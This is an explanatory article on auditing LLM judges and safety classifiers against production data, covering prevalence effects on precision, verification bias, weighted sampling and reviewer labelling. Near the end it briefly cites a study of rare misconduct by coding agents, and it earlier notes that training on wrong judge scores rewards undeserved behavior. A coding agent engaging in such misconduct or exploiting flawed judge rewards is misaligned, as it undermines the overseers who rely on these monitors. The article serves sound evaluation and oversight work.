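# Checking automated evaluators of language models against production data and real-world outcomes

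## What automated evaluators do and how they can be wrong

An automated evaluator is a program that scores or labels the output of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) in place of a person. Most are either judges or classifiers. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. A classifier assigns each output to one of a fixed set of categories, such as allowed or disallowed content. The two types overlap, since a judge that can only answer "sound" or "defective" is also a classifier, and the same arithmetic applies to both.

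Suppose an online shop has a customer-support assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day. When a conversation ends, a judge receives the transcript, the shop's policies and a rubric, and marks the conversation as sound or defective. A conversation is defective if, for example, the assistant promised a refund that the shop does not offer, or kept asking for an order number that the customer had already given. Every morning the developers get a count of defective conversations, but they do not yet know whether the count is right.

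The case for using a judge is mostly practical. At five minutes each, reading all the conversations would occupy about a hundred people full time. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) notes that expert ratings are costly and hard to scale, while a model's ratings are quick and cheap. One team that measures how much content on an online platform breaks the platform's rules found that labelling by language model was about 15 times faster than a human-only process and cost less than a tenth as much, which made daily measurement feasible (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026). Older automatic measures are no substitute, because they count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, and in open-ended dialogue those counts track human judgement only weakly (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, *Building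 Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, 2026).

At Nubank, the digital bank where Gupta and colleagues work, judges screen new versions of the support assistant's instructions before release. Staff write the new versions, and judges score each one on real or simulated conversations. Only versions that match or beat the current scores go on to an A/B test, in which some customers get the new version and others the old one. Other verdicts are displayed on dashboards, and some take effect immediately. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes applications that submit every prompt and response to a safety classifier, which blocks what it labels unsafe. Verdicts are also used in training. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists their use as reward signals for reinforcement learning, where a model adjusts towards answers that score well, and in selecting machine-written training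 data.

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the evaluator is used. On a dashboard, it slightly changes a metric that people may not act on. In a blocking system, it cuts a customer off mid-conversation. In training, it rewards the assistant for whatever behavior earned the undeserved score.

### The four results of a verdict

Some judges make mistakes because they lack a fact. Luo and Gao (2026) observe in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* that whether "we ship to that address in three days" is true depends on the particular business. A judge without that business's delivery information can only guess. Others have biases. Gupta and colleagues list a preference for longer answers, a preference for text from the judge's own model, and sensitivity to small changes in the rubric's wording.

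Each verdict has one of four results. The judge can flag a defective conversation (a true positive) or pass it (a false negative), and it can pass a sound conversation (a true negative) or flag it (a false positive, or false alarm). Throughout, "positive" means that the defect is present, just as a positive medical test indicates disease. Some papers, such as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), instead treat a correct response as the positive case. Their "sensitivity" is therefore specificity as defined below, and readers have to swap the two before comparing figures.

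Sorting verdicts into these four boxes requires a reference label for each conversation, meaning the label that the team treats as correct. It usually comes from one or more human reviewers. Suppose the shop's developers collect 1,000 old conversations, of which reviewers called 500 defective and 500 sound. The judge flags 400 of the defective ones and 50 of the sound ones. Five quantities describe this result:

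- Sensitivity is the share of truly defective outputs that the evaluator flags: 400 of 500, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of truly sound outputs that the evaluator passes: 450 of 500, or 90%.
- Prevalence is the true share of outputs that have the defect, here 50%.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are defective: 400 of 450, or 89%.
- Net detection rate is sensitivity plus specificity minus one: 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70. A perfect evaluator scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Below 0, the verdicts point the wrong way. Statisticians also know it as Youden's J.

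The developers are satisfied with 89% and deploy the judge. But most conversations in live traffic go well. Suppose that 5% are defective and that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| | Test set | One day of live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Defective, flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Defective, passed | 100 | 100 |
| Sound, flagged | 50 | 950 |
| Sound, passed | 450 | 8,550 |
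| Prevalence | 50% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Net detection rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 89% | 30% |

The judge has not changed, and it even faces the same number of defective conversations. But it now also sees 9,500 sound ones, and a 10% false-alarm rate on 9,500 conversations produces 950 false alarms. Seven flags in ten are wrong. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

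precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The morning count is off as well: the judge flags 1,350 conversations, or 13.5%, when the true rate is 5%.

Drops this large occur with real detectors. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured one detector's precision on three pools of data. It averaged 95.5% in the two pools where 100% and 82% of the items were true cases, but was 18.3% in the third, where only 10.5% were. Bayes' rule had predicted 17.7% for that pool. Precision can be even lower when defects are rarer. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as citation checkers, calculates that if 2% of entries were bad, GPT-5.1's precision would be 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms.

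Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is no more reliable. The shop's judge classifies 89.5% of live conversations correctly. A program that passed every conversation would be correct on 95% of them, with a net detection rate of zero. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, shows the same problem with two real judges and 1,000 labelled examples, of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the harmless items. Judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and precision (41% against 32%), but A has the higher net detection rate (0.61 against 0.49).

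Collot and colleagues prefer A because the net detection rate determines how much of a real change appears in the measured rate. If the shop's assistant improves and its true defect rate drops from 5% to 3%, the flagged rate drops from 13.5% to 12.1%. The measured drop is 1.4 points, or 0.70 of the real 2-point drop. This is the property that matters for comparing two versions of a product. It is less clearly the right measure when a small team has to review every flag, and that team might reasonably choose B because it gives them a shorter queue. Collot and colleagues also advise looking at the separate error rates.

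### Why one good benchmark result is not enough

According to Kim, teams that replace human raters with a judge typically justify it by reporting how well the two agree. They measure agreement once, on a fixed set of examples, often with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. Like precision, kappa depends on how common failures are. It falls from 0.70 in the shop's test set to 0.39 in live traffic, even though the judge's error rates stay the same, because two raters will agree most of the time by chance when nearly everything is sound.

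That calculation optimistically assumed that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. They can change too, since a judge that catches blatant failures in a hand-picked test set may miss the subtler ones that customers run into. Tuning the judge makes this problem worse. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 hand-labelled examples and adjusted the prompt of a DeepSeek judge until its scores came closer to the human labels. On 108 examples held back from the tuning, the judge's agreement with the human labels fell from 0.555 to 0.350, measured by weighted kappa. A second model, Kimi, stayed at 0.71 with the same prompt. The tuning score alone would not have shown which judge would do worse on new examples. A held-out set drawn the same way as the tuning set is also no substitute for production data. Lee and colleagues note that people usually build labelled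 sets in advance to study how a judge errs, while live data arrives later, in batches whose make-up keeps changing.

The product also changes. When the shop adds a returns procedure or starts selling in another country, the judge has to evaluate conversations unlike any in the test set. The company that supplies the underlying model may also update it, so *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* calls for a fresh check against trusted labels at every model update. Luo and Gao would re-estimate the net detection rate after any change to the product, the traffic, the guideline, the process behind the reference labels, or the judge's prompt or model. Without such checks, a judge's errors can go unnoticed. At Meta, a panel of judges had been in production for over a year before its first audit found that it detected one type of failure no better than chance.

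Checking whether a judge is right involves three questions: whether it matches people's labels, whether those labels match outcomes (what happened afterwards, such as a solved problem or a cancelled subscription), and whether both answers stay true over time. A team can have a good answer to one and none to the others. The shop's judge might reproduce the reviewers' labels perfectly while the reviewers mark down curt replies that customers are happy with. A researcher who works on voice interfaces for cars saw something similar. When test users spoke to the system, it did something only roughly related to the request, and the engineers called it a bug, but the users were delighted because it had done what they wanted.

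### How product teams evaluate now

That story comes from *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), for which van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. The practitioners worked at organisations ranging from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies. Seventeen of them collected user feedback and fifteen worked with domain experts. Twelve began with "vibe checks", in which they informally tried the product to see whether the output felt right. Thirteen ran some kind of automated test, but only three used a language model as a judge. Another had rejected using one on the grounds that nobody could trace how it reached its verdict.

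The gap in the title is between having a result and knowing what to do about it, and 17 of the 19 interviewees described it. One interviewee's team tracked groundedness, which is how far an answer rests on the documents that the system retrieved. This person asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5 and whether it would withdraw the product over bad scores, and the best reply was that the team would watch the trend. Van der Maden and colleagues attribute the problem partly to vague feedback and partly to the number of interacting parts, since a low score may come from the prompt, the retrieval step, the model or its settings. If nobody has checked the judge, the score itself may also be wrong.

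They also defend vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems, whereas earlier researchers had treated them as a stopgap until better metrics arrived. This seems right for working out what should count as a defect. One interviewee turned gut reactions into a written list of quality markers, which is how a usable rubric often starts. But a team needs to count defects to tell a 5% defect rate from a 3% one, because nobody can do that by feel.

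A larger study from the same year, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), found judges in wider use. It surveyed people who run deployed agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Of the 31 who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% had people check outputs, 52% used a model as judge, and 39% did both. In 15 of 20 detailed case studies, the team had no benchmark set. Both studies recruited largely through professional networks and relied on what people said they did, and neither sample is large, so the percentages are rough. The use of judges may well have grown since 2025.

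One habit in the case studies is worth copying. Every team that used a judge paired it with human review: the judge attached a confidence score to each response, low-confidence cases went to experts, and so did a random share of the high-confidence ones. Without that random share, nobody would see the mistakes that a judge makes confidently. Turning such spot checks into a measurement takes six steps:

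1. Sample production conversations at random, including ones that the judge passed. This is the audit sample.
2. Label each one, using human reviewers who have not seen the judge's verdict, or a later outcome.
3. Compare the verdicts with the labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity.
4. Correct the reported defect rate for those errors.
5. Act on the disagreements, which may call for a change to the assistant, the judge, the labels or the guideline.
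6. Repeat on a schedule, and whenever the traffic, the product or the evaluator changes.

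## Choosing which production interactions to check

An audit starts from the sampling frame, which is the list of interactions a team can sample. The frame is nearly always smaller than the full traffic. Some customers opt out of having their conversations reused, and a business client's contract may forbid outsiders from reading its conversations. Temporary chats expire, and users delete others before anyone reviews them. A conversation that a safety filter cut off may contain no answer to judge. Limits in a team's tools exclude more conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, says its rates describe a "filtered slice" of ChatGPT traffic, in part because OpenAI's pipeline could not process conversations with attachments.

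Missing conversations often differ from the rest. At the online shop, a photo of a broken kettle usually comes with a request for a refund, and wrongly promised refunds are among the defects the judge is meant to catch. A sampling frame that leaves out conversations with attachments would probably understate the defect rate, however large the sample. De-identification software that strips names, addresses and order numbers from a transcript can also remove the details a reviewer needs to tell whether the answer was correct.

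The effect of the gap depends on its size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives limits for the case where nothing is known about the unreviewed outputs, and the same reasoning applies to traffic outside the frame. Suppose that 20% of the shop's conversations are off limits to reviewers and that 1% of the others are defective. The overall defect rate is then 0.8% if none of the excluded conversations is defective and 20.8% if all of them are. The upper figure is implausible, but the team cannot rule it out from the labels alone. If the judge is allowed to process conversations that people may not read, the team can at least compare how often it flags the excluded conversations and the others.

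The team also has to decide what counts as one item. Williams and colleagues sample single user messages, so a long conversation is more likely to be sampled from than a short one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes a system that runs daily at the image-sharing platform Pinterest. It measures the share of views that went to violating content, because one post may have many views and another none. The shop counts each conversation as one item.

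### What a uniform sample finds

Suppose the shop's developers have improved the assistant and replaced the judge. Over ten days the assistant handles 100,000 conversations, of which 1% are defective. The new judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 2,970 | 3,570 |
| Passed | 400 | 96,030 | 96,430 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

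The developers see only the right-hand column. To fill in the rest, they could draw a uniform sample, in which every conversation has the same chance of selection. This needs no weighting, and they can later use the same sample to answer questions that nobody had thought of when it was drawn. A sample of 500 conversations measures specificity to within about 1.5 points, because nearly all of the 500 are sound.

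A sample of 500 measures sensitivity badly because it contains only about 5 defects, of which the judge will have flagged perhaps 3. The resulting estimate of 60% happens to be correct, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%. About one such sample in seven contains no missed defects, so the judge appears to catch every defect.

Misses are hard to find because only 0.41% of the passed conversations are defective. A reviewer who reads these conversations at random gets through about 240 for each miss, so finding 20 takes about 4,800 reviews. At five minutes each, that is 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one person. Even if the developers knew exactly how many flags were real, 20 misses would only narrow the sensitivity to between about 49% and 71%.

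### Verification bias

A team facing those ten weeks may prefer to review only the conversations the judge flagged. Reading all 3,570 turns up 600 real defects, so the precision is 17%. But the team can't tell from this review whether the conversations the judge passed contain 4 defects or 4,000. The precision would be 17% either way, while the judge's sensitivity would be 99% with 4 missed defects and 13% with 4,000.

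Doctors encountered this problem first. A patient whose scan looks bad is more likely to have the invasive test that settles the diagnosis, so patients with positive scans are over-represented among those who have it. The resulting error is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the first correction for it in 1983. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) illustrates it with a heart scan given to 2,688 patients. Only 471 had the definitive test, and 427 of them had a positive scan. Among those 471, the scan has a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14.4%, but both figures depend heavily on which patients had the definitive test.

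Adding a few passed items does not help if the team then pools everything. Say the shop's reviewers read all 3,570 flags and 1,000 randomly chosen passed conversations, and find 4 misses among the latter. Pooled, that is 600 defects caught out of 604, a sensitivity of 99%. The pooled specificity is 25%, since 996 sound conversations passed and 2,970 did not. The correction is to scale each group back to its real size:

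sensitivity = (F × p) / (F × p + P × q)

Here F is the number of flagged conversations and p the share of reviewed flags that are real. P is the number of passed conversations and q the share of reviewed passes that are defective. With the shop's numbers, F × p is 600 and P × q is 96,430 × 0.004, or 386. The estimate is 600 / (600 + 386), or 61%.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that search medical records for patients with a given condition. It recommends reviewing every flagged patient and a random sample of the others, then scaling each group back to its share of all patients. Across 162 simulated settings, pooling the reviews without scaling overstated sensitivity by 13 points on average and understated specificity by 38. Scaling removed nearly all of the error.

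The correction assumes that, among the passed conversations, the chance of review does not depend on whether the conversation is defective (in statistical terms, the unreviewed labels are "missing at random"). Reviews that begin with a support agent forwarding something odd break this assumption, because agents forward bad conversations more readily than good ones. Tang and colleagues simulated a mild violation, in which the odds of review were 1.2 times as high for true cases. The estimated sensitivity was too low, and the confidence intervals missed the true value more often. A computer should therefore pick which passed conversations to review. Forwarded conversations are still worth reading but should be left out of the estimate.

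### Weighting a skewed sample

Scaling two groups back to size is a simple case of a general rule. If an item had probability π of entering the sample, it stands for 1/π items in the traffic. To estimate the number of defects, reviewers label each sampled item 1 if it is defective and 0 if it is sound, and the team adds up label/π:

estimated defects = Σ (labelᵢ / πᵢ)

A team can estimate the defect rate by adding up 1/π for each defective conversation in the sample, where π is that conversation's probability of selection, and dividing the sum by the total number of production conversations. This weight, called the inverse-probability weight, makes a deliberately skewed sample usable if the team knows every π and none is zero, since weighting cannot account for conversations that had no chance of selection.

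In a stratified sample, the team divides the traffic into groups (strata) and samples each at its own rate. Suppose the shop's developers have time for 2,000 reviews and use 500 on flagged conversations and 1,500 on passed ones. Each reviewed conversation then represents 3,570/500, or 7.1, conversations if it was flagged and 96,430/1,500, or 64.3, if it passed. The reviewers find about 84 defects in the flagged conversations and 6 in the passed ones. The unweighted defect rate is 90 in 2,000, or 4.5%. Weighting each defect by the number of conversations it represents gives 84 × 7.1 + 6 × 64.3, or about 990 defects in 100,000, which is close to the true 1%.

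Weighting removes the bias, but the estimates can still be noisy. Tang and colleagues could check this because their team had read the records of all 3,336 breast cancer patients in their study. Of the 2,503 with enough follow-up, 108 had a recurrence within three years, and the search program's true sensitivity was 63%. The researchers then simulated reviewing only the flagged patients and a sample of 125 others, and repeated this 500 times with new samples. The estimates averaged 66%, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 45% to 87%, so a team that draws only one sample could get an estimate far from the true value.

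Sometimes the reviewers find no misses. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, even though the estimate is still uncertain. Tang and colleagues instead calculate the largest number of misses that could plausibly have escaped the sample. If the shop's reviewers read 500 passed conversations and find no defects, which has about a one in eight chance, the passed pool could still contain up to about 700. The shop should therefore report a sensitivity of at least 46%, rather than 100%.

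Stratifying by the judge's verdict also helps only modestly with measuring misses. With 2,000 reviews, a uniform sample estimates the sensitivity of the shop's judge with a standard error of about 11 points. Reviewing 300 flagged and 1,700 passed interactions instead reduces it to about 9.5. The gain is small because defects are still just as rare among the passed interactions, which make up 96% of the traffic.

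### A second signal for finding misses

To do better, the developers need a signal other than the judge's verdict to separate good conversations from bad ones among those the judge passed. They could use whether the customer wrote in again about the same order within two days, or a simple program that compares any refund promised in the chat with the shop's written policy. Suppose such a signal marks 5% of sound conversations. Its usefulness then depends on how many of the 400 missed defects it also marks.

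| Missed defects marked by the signal | Marked conversations in the passed pool | Missed defects among them | Reviews to find 20 | Reviews to estimate the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | – | – | 4,820 | 4,820 |
| 80% | 5,122 | 320 | 320 | 1,950 |
| 50% | 5,002 | 200 | 500 | 3,460 |
| 5% | 4,822 | 20 | 4,820 | 4,820 |

The last column shows how many reviews are needed to estimate the total number of misses as precisely as 4,820 random reviews would, if reviews are split between marked and unmarked conversations by Neyman allocation. This is the most efficient split, and it gives each group reviews in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels.

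A signal that marks some of the misses helps much more with finding them than with counting them. If it marks half of the misses, a developer who wants examples to fix the judge needs almost ten times fewer reviews to find each one. But it reduces the reviews needed to count them by only 28%, because 200 defects remain among the 91,000 unmarked conversations, and reviewers have to check those conversations too. Even with the 80% signal, most of the reviews go to unmarked conversations. With the developers' budget of 2,000 reviews, 300 of them on flags, the 80% signal lowers the standard error of the sensitivity from 9.5 points to about 6.5. The lower figure is somewhat optimistic, since the reviewers would expect to find only one miss among the unmarked conversations they read, and it would count as 78 misses in the estimate.

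The bottom row shows a signal that has the same blind spot as the judge. It marks missed defects no more often than sound conversations, so it doesn't help find them. It can still look excellent if the developers test it on the 600 defects that the judge caught. It may well mark 80% of those, because they are the obvious ones. This is verification bias again, now in the test of the signal. If the developers then trust the signal and review only marked conversations, they will conclude that the judge missed about 20 defects and has a sensitivity of 97%. Only a random sample of passed, unmarked conversations would reveal the error. A second judge is especially likely to share the blind spot if it is built on the same model, or if it is given the same rubric and lacks the same facts.

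*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows how a blind spot of this sort wastes a budget. In its experiments, a cheap judge scored every output, a stronger judge scored a sample, and quality dropped on one topic without the cheap judge detecting it. One rule sent outputs to the stronger judge whenever the cheap judge's score was close to the pass mark. It detected the drop, but only by spending almost 90% of what it would cost to run the stronger judge on everything. Another rule, which predicted how informative each new label would be, gave a reading of zero throughout because the cheap judge rated the bad outputs too highly. Testing each topic separately worked better. It detected a mild drop that a test on the pooled traffic never detected at the same budgets, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of the outputs.

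### Sampling by confidence or risk score

Many evaluators produce a score as well as a verdict. Sending reviewers only the outputs with the least certain verdicts is a good way to collect hard cases, but it measures the evaluator's performance no better than reviewing only flagged outputs does.

Scores make good strata even when they are inaccurate, as long as answers with higher scores are more often correct. Choi and colleagues asked language models for their confidence in their own answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Most were overconfident, but the answers they gave with more confidence were still more often correct. The number of reviews per stratum mattered more. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of one set of questions correctly, and the researchers tried to estimate that figure from 200 labels. The typical error was 4.56 points with an equal number of labels in each confidence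 band and 2.46 points with labels in proportion to the size of the band. By the usual formula, a simple random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than not stratifying. Most answers were in a few high-confidence bands, but the equal split put most of the labels in other bands.

Importance sampling does away with bands and gives every item its own probability. Pinterest's system computes a sampling weight for each post, where C is the number of views that day and s is a risk score from the models that enforce the site's rules:

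w = C × (s^γ + ε)

The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favors risky posts. When γ is 0, the score has no effect. The small constant ε gives every post a chance of selection, even if its score is near zero, and new posts without a score get the day's median. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its weight w, and the estimate divides each sampled post's contribution by that chance. To sample from a stream, the system picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each post, computes −log(U)/w, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. A language model then labels the sampled posts, and people check a random subset of those labels. The risk score affects only which posts enter the sample and is never used as a label.

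In three policy areas, this raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 over sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. But setting γ too high can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1.

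This happens because, when a sample strongly favours risky items, the few low-risk items in it get very large weights, and one unexpected result among them dominates the estimate. If a conversation at the shop had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection and turned out to be defective, it would add 10,000 defects to an estimate that should be 1,000. A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give an equally precise estimate. It is calculated as (Σa)²/Σa², where a is each item's weight in the estimate. At γ = 4, Pinterest's 10,000 simulated labels had an effective sample size of about 100.

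A poor risk score does less harm than a poor choice of γ. When the Pinterest researchers made the simulated score much worse at telling violations from other posts, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, though the interval grew 63% wider. This is reassuring for a team whose risk model changes every few months, provided the team stores each item's selection probability on the day of the draw. Recomputing the probabilities later with a newer model would give the wrong weights.

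For the rarest failures, skewed sampling may be the only option. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the skew. This works only if someone already has a fair idea of where failures are likely.

### Whether adaptive sampling is worth the trouble

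All of these designs fix the probabilities before the reviewers start. An adaptive design, also called active testing, uses the labels collected so far to decide what to label next. If the first hundred reviews turn up problems with returns, the next hundred can concentrate on returns.

In theory, the gain from choosing which items to label can be large. The ideal is to sample each item in proportion to the size of its error, but the errors are unknown before labelling, so in practice a second model, the surrogate, predicts them. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines such predictions with weights that keep the estimate unbiased, and mixes in some uniform sampling so that no item's probability falls to zero. On image classification and on predicting numbers from tables, its estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods using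 the same number of labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports low-error estimates from few labels on four text-classification tasks. It also notes that a team normally runs the procedure once and does not know the true answer, so it cannot tell whether its particular sample gave an accurate estimate.

Results on longer, free-form answers are less encouraging. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the same weighting method to such answers in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, but it did not beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate sometimes had low uncertainty on questions that were hard for the tested model. Those questions were unlikely to be selected, so they received huge weights when they were. Using a better measure of uncertainty did not fix this.

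Liu and colleagues used stratified sampling. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much the answers disagreed, and labeled more questions from the groups where disagreement suggested more variable results. This reached the same precision as uniform sampling with 22.9% fewer labels on average. The method is not adaptive, since it fixes the allocation before labeling begins. It also limits the effect of the smaller model's mistakes, because all the questions in a group share one weight.

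*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) re-examines a method that labels an item with a probability based partly on a model's uncertainty about it and partly on a constant. In a post-election survey, the confidence intervals were slightly narrower when the constant had all the weight. On three other datasets, using only the constant did about as well as including uncertainty. Sfyraki and Wang also show that a constant probability is best among rules that use only past items and ignore the current one. This result does not cover rules that consider the current item, such as uncertainty-driven sampling, although Li cites it as proof that such sampling has no advantage in the long run. The evidence on those rules comes from the experiments.

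*The minimax value of outcome feedback in budget-constrained adaptive sampling* (2026) deals with estimating a single rate on a fixed budget when the data come through several channels and a failed attempt uses as much of the budget as a successful one. In this setting, the best Bayesian estimate never requires choosing channels based on the answers received so far. But the result assumes that the rate is the same in every channel, and strata are useful precisely when their rates differ.

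Tang and colleagues also ran the test closest to the shop's situation. They reviewed a first batch of unflagged patients, estimated where the misses were concentrated, and moved the remaining reviews there if the expected gain was large enough. In simulations where a risk score strongly predicted the misses, this cut the error by about 4%. On the breast cancer records, it helped for recurrence within four years, but at three and five years it did slightly worse than plain random sampling on most measures. A first batch of 75 patients contains one or two misses, which give very little information about where to review next.

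A fixed stratified design is therefore the sensible default for estimating a rate, and a team would need a well-tested surrogate before trying anything more complex. To look for failures as well, the shop's developers could select 1,600 of their 2,000 reviews with fixed probabilities and let the reviewers choose the other 400 wherever they suspect trouble. Those 400 would probably reveal more of the judge's mistakes per hour than the rest, but the developers would have to exclude them from the reported rate because their selection probabilities are unknown.

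## Labelling production conversations with human reviewers

After the shop's developers draw an audit sample, someone has to label each conversation in it as defective or not. To produce these reference labels, someone writes a guideline that defines a defect, a reviewer reads each conversation alongside the relevant evidence, and other people settle disagreements and check the results. A mistake at any step distorts the judge's measured error rates, because they are calculated as if the reference labels were correct.

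### The guideline and the evidence

At Meta, Luo and Gao work on assistants that answer customers on behalf of businesses. Under their guideline, reviewers judge whether the assistant completed every valid task in a conversation and, if not, what prevented it. Reviewers choose one of seven end states. Spam and conversations that the customer abandoned have their own end states, so they do not automatically count as failures. The guideline also separates two causes of failure. In a model-capability gap, which Meta's engineers can fix, the assistant could have answered but did not. In a knowledge-coverage gap, the business never supplied the information, so only the business can fix it.

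A labelling form without the right categories loses information that the reviewer noticed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automated judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. It described a problem with the shopping cart or the order confirmation in 114 notes, and filed 113 of them under brand voice. A human reviewer limited to the same three categories would have had the same problem. It helps to have reviewers write a reason beside each label, as experts do in Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Build an expert judge*.

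Reviewers also need to see the whole conversation. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test conversations, the customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about coffee, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. The last reply alone does not show whether the agent confirmed the right thing, so their reviewers read every turn and the agent's tool calls, which record its menu searches and changes to the cart.

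Reviewers need the customer's own records to check factual claims. *CARGO* (Chhabra, Patel and Medrano, 2026) describes a technical-support assistant at Dell whose reference answers usually concern another customer's case. When a standard judge compared correct answers with these reference answers, it marked every one as wrong because the case numbers and dates differed. A person working from the same reference answers could make the same mistake. *CARGO* sorts claims into supported, contradicted and unverifiable. The shop's reviewers could use "cannot tell" in the same way, provided that the developers then look for the missing evidence or report those conversations as unresolved, because counting them as sound would hide defects.

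The records should also date from the time of the conversation, since a price that was correct then will look wrong if it has since changed. At Meta, all the judges take their evidence from one versioned store, so two judges cannot score a conversation against different facts.

### Labelling before seeing the verdict

A judge's verdict influences the labels of reviewers who see it, although checking verdicts seems quicker than labelling from scratch and Chrome for Developers recommends it to save experts' time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this kind of influence with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes to excerpts from community discussions about subjects such as vaccination. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by a language model, either as text beside the excerpt or already highlighted on the form.

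A majority of the five people labelling each excerpt chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested themes when they couldn't see the suggestions and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on the presentation. All five chose 8% of the suggested themes when working unaided and 38% when the form highlighted them. One theme appeared 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted ones. Labelling also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without suggestions, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the difference.

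Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of labels to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The second score was higher because people had copied the model's answers. The reviewers were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and experts checking a refund against a written policy may be harder to sway. But if they are swayed, the error could be large. Suppose the shop's reviewers would always be right on their own, but after seeing the judge's verdict, they accept it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. Across the 100,000 conversations, they would accept 1,485 of the judge's 2,970 false alarms as defects and 200 of its 400 misses as sound. The judge's measured sensitivity would be 2,085 / 2,285, or 91%, when the true figure is 60%.

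The reviewer should therefore record a label before seeing the judge's verdict. The queue should also mix flagged and passed conversations, since a reviewer who knows that every conversation was flagged in effect knows the verdict. The verdict is still useful afterwards. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its writer, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgement, and the output sometimes helped them find examples they had overlooked.

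### Agreement between reviewers

Using a single reviewer costs less, but the judge is then tested against labels that reflect that person's quirks. As a partial check, Chrome for Developers suggests having the reviewer relabel a random 10% a week later without seeing the earlier answers. Two reviewers can reveal disagreements, and a third can break ties. Dell's protocol has two people label every item and a third settle the differences, while Netflix uses a panel of three.

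Teams often summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two reviewers agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chrome for Developers sets a target of 0.61 and treats anything lower as a sign that the rubric is too vague.

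That rule can mislead because kappa falls when defects are rare, as it did for the shop's first judge. Suppose two shop reviewers each catch 80% of defects and pass 98% of sound conversations, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the conversations are defective, the reviewers agree on 82% of them and kappa is 0.63, just above the target. If the same reviewers use the same rubric on a random sample of live traffic in which 1% of conversations are defective, they agree on 96% but kappa is only 0.22.

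Kappa can be negative even when two people mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of summaries of court judgments, two annotators gave identical scores for one quality 78.6% of the time, but kappa was −0.11 because nearly every score was a 4 or a 5. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found kappas near or below zero between judges and people on rare kinds of misconduct by coding agents. After reading the judges' reasoning, its researchers attributed the negative kappas largely to the rarity of the misconduct rather than to guessing. Raw agreement, by contrast, looks too good. Across the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 85% agreement on a widely used set of chatbot conversations corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48.

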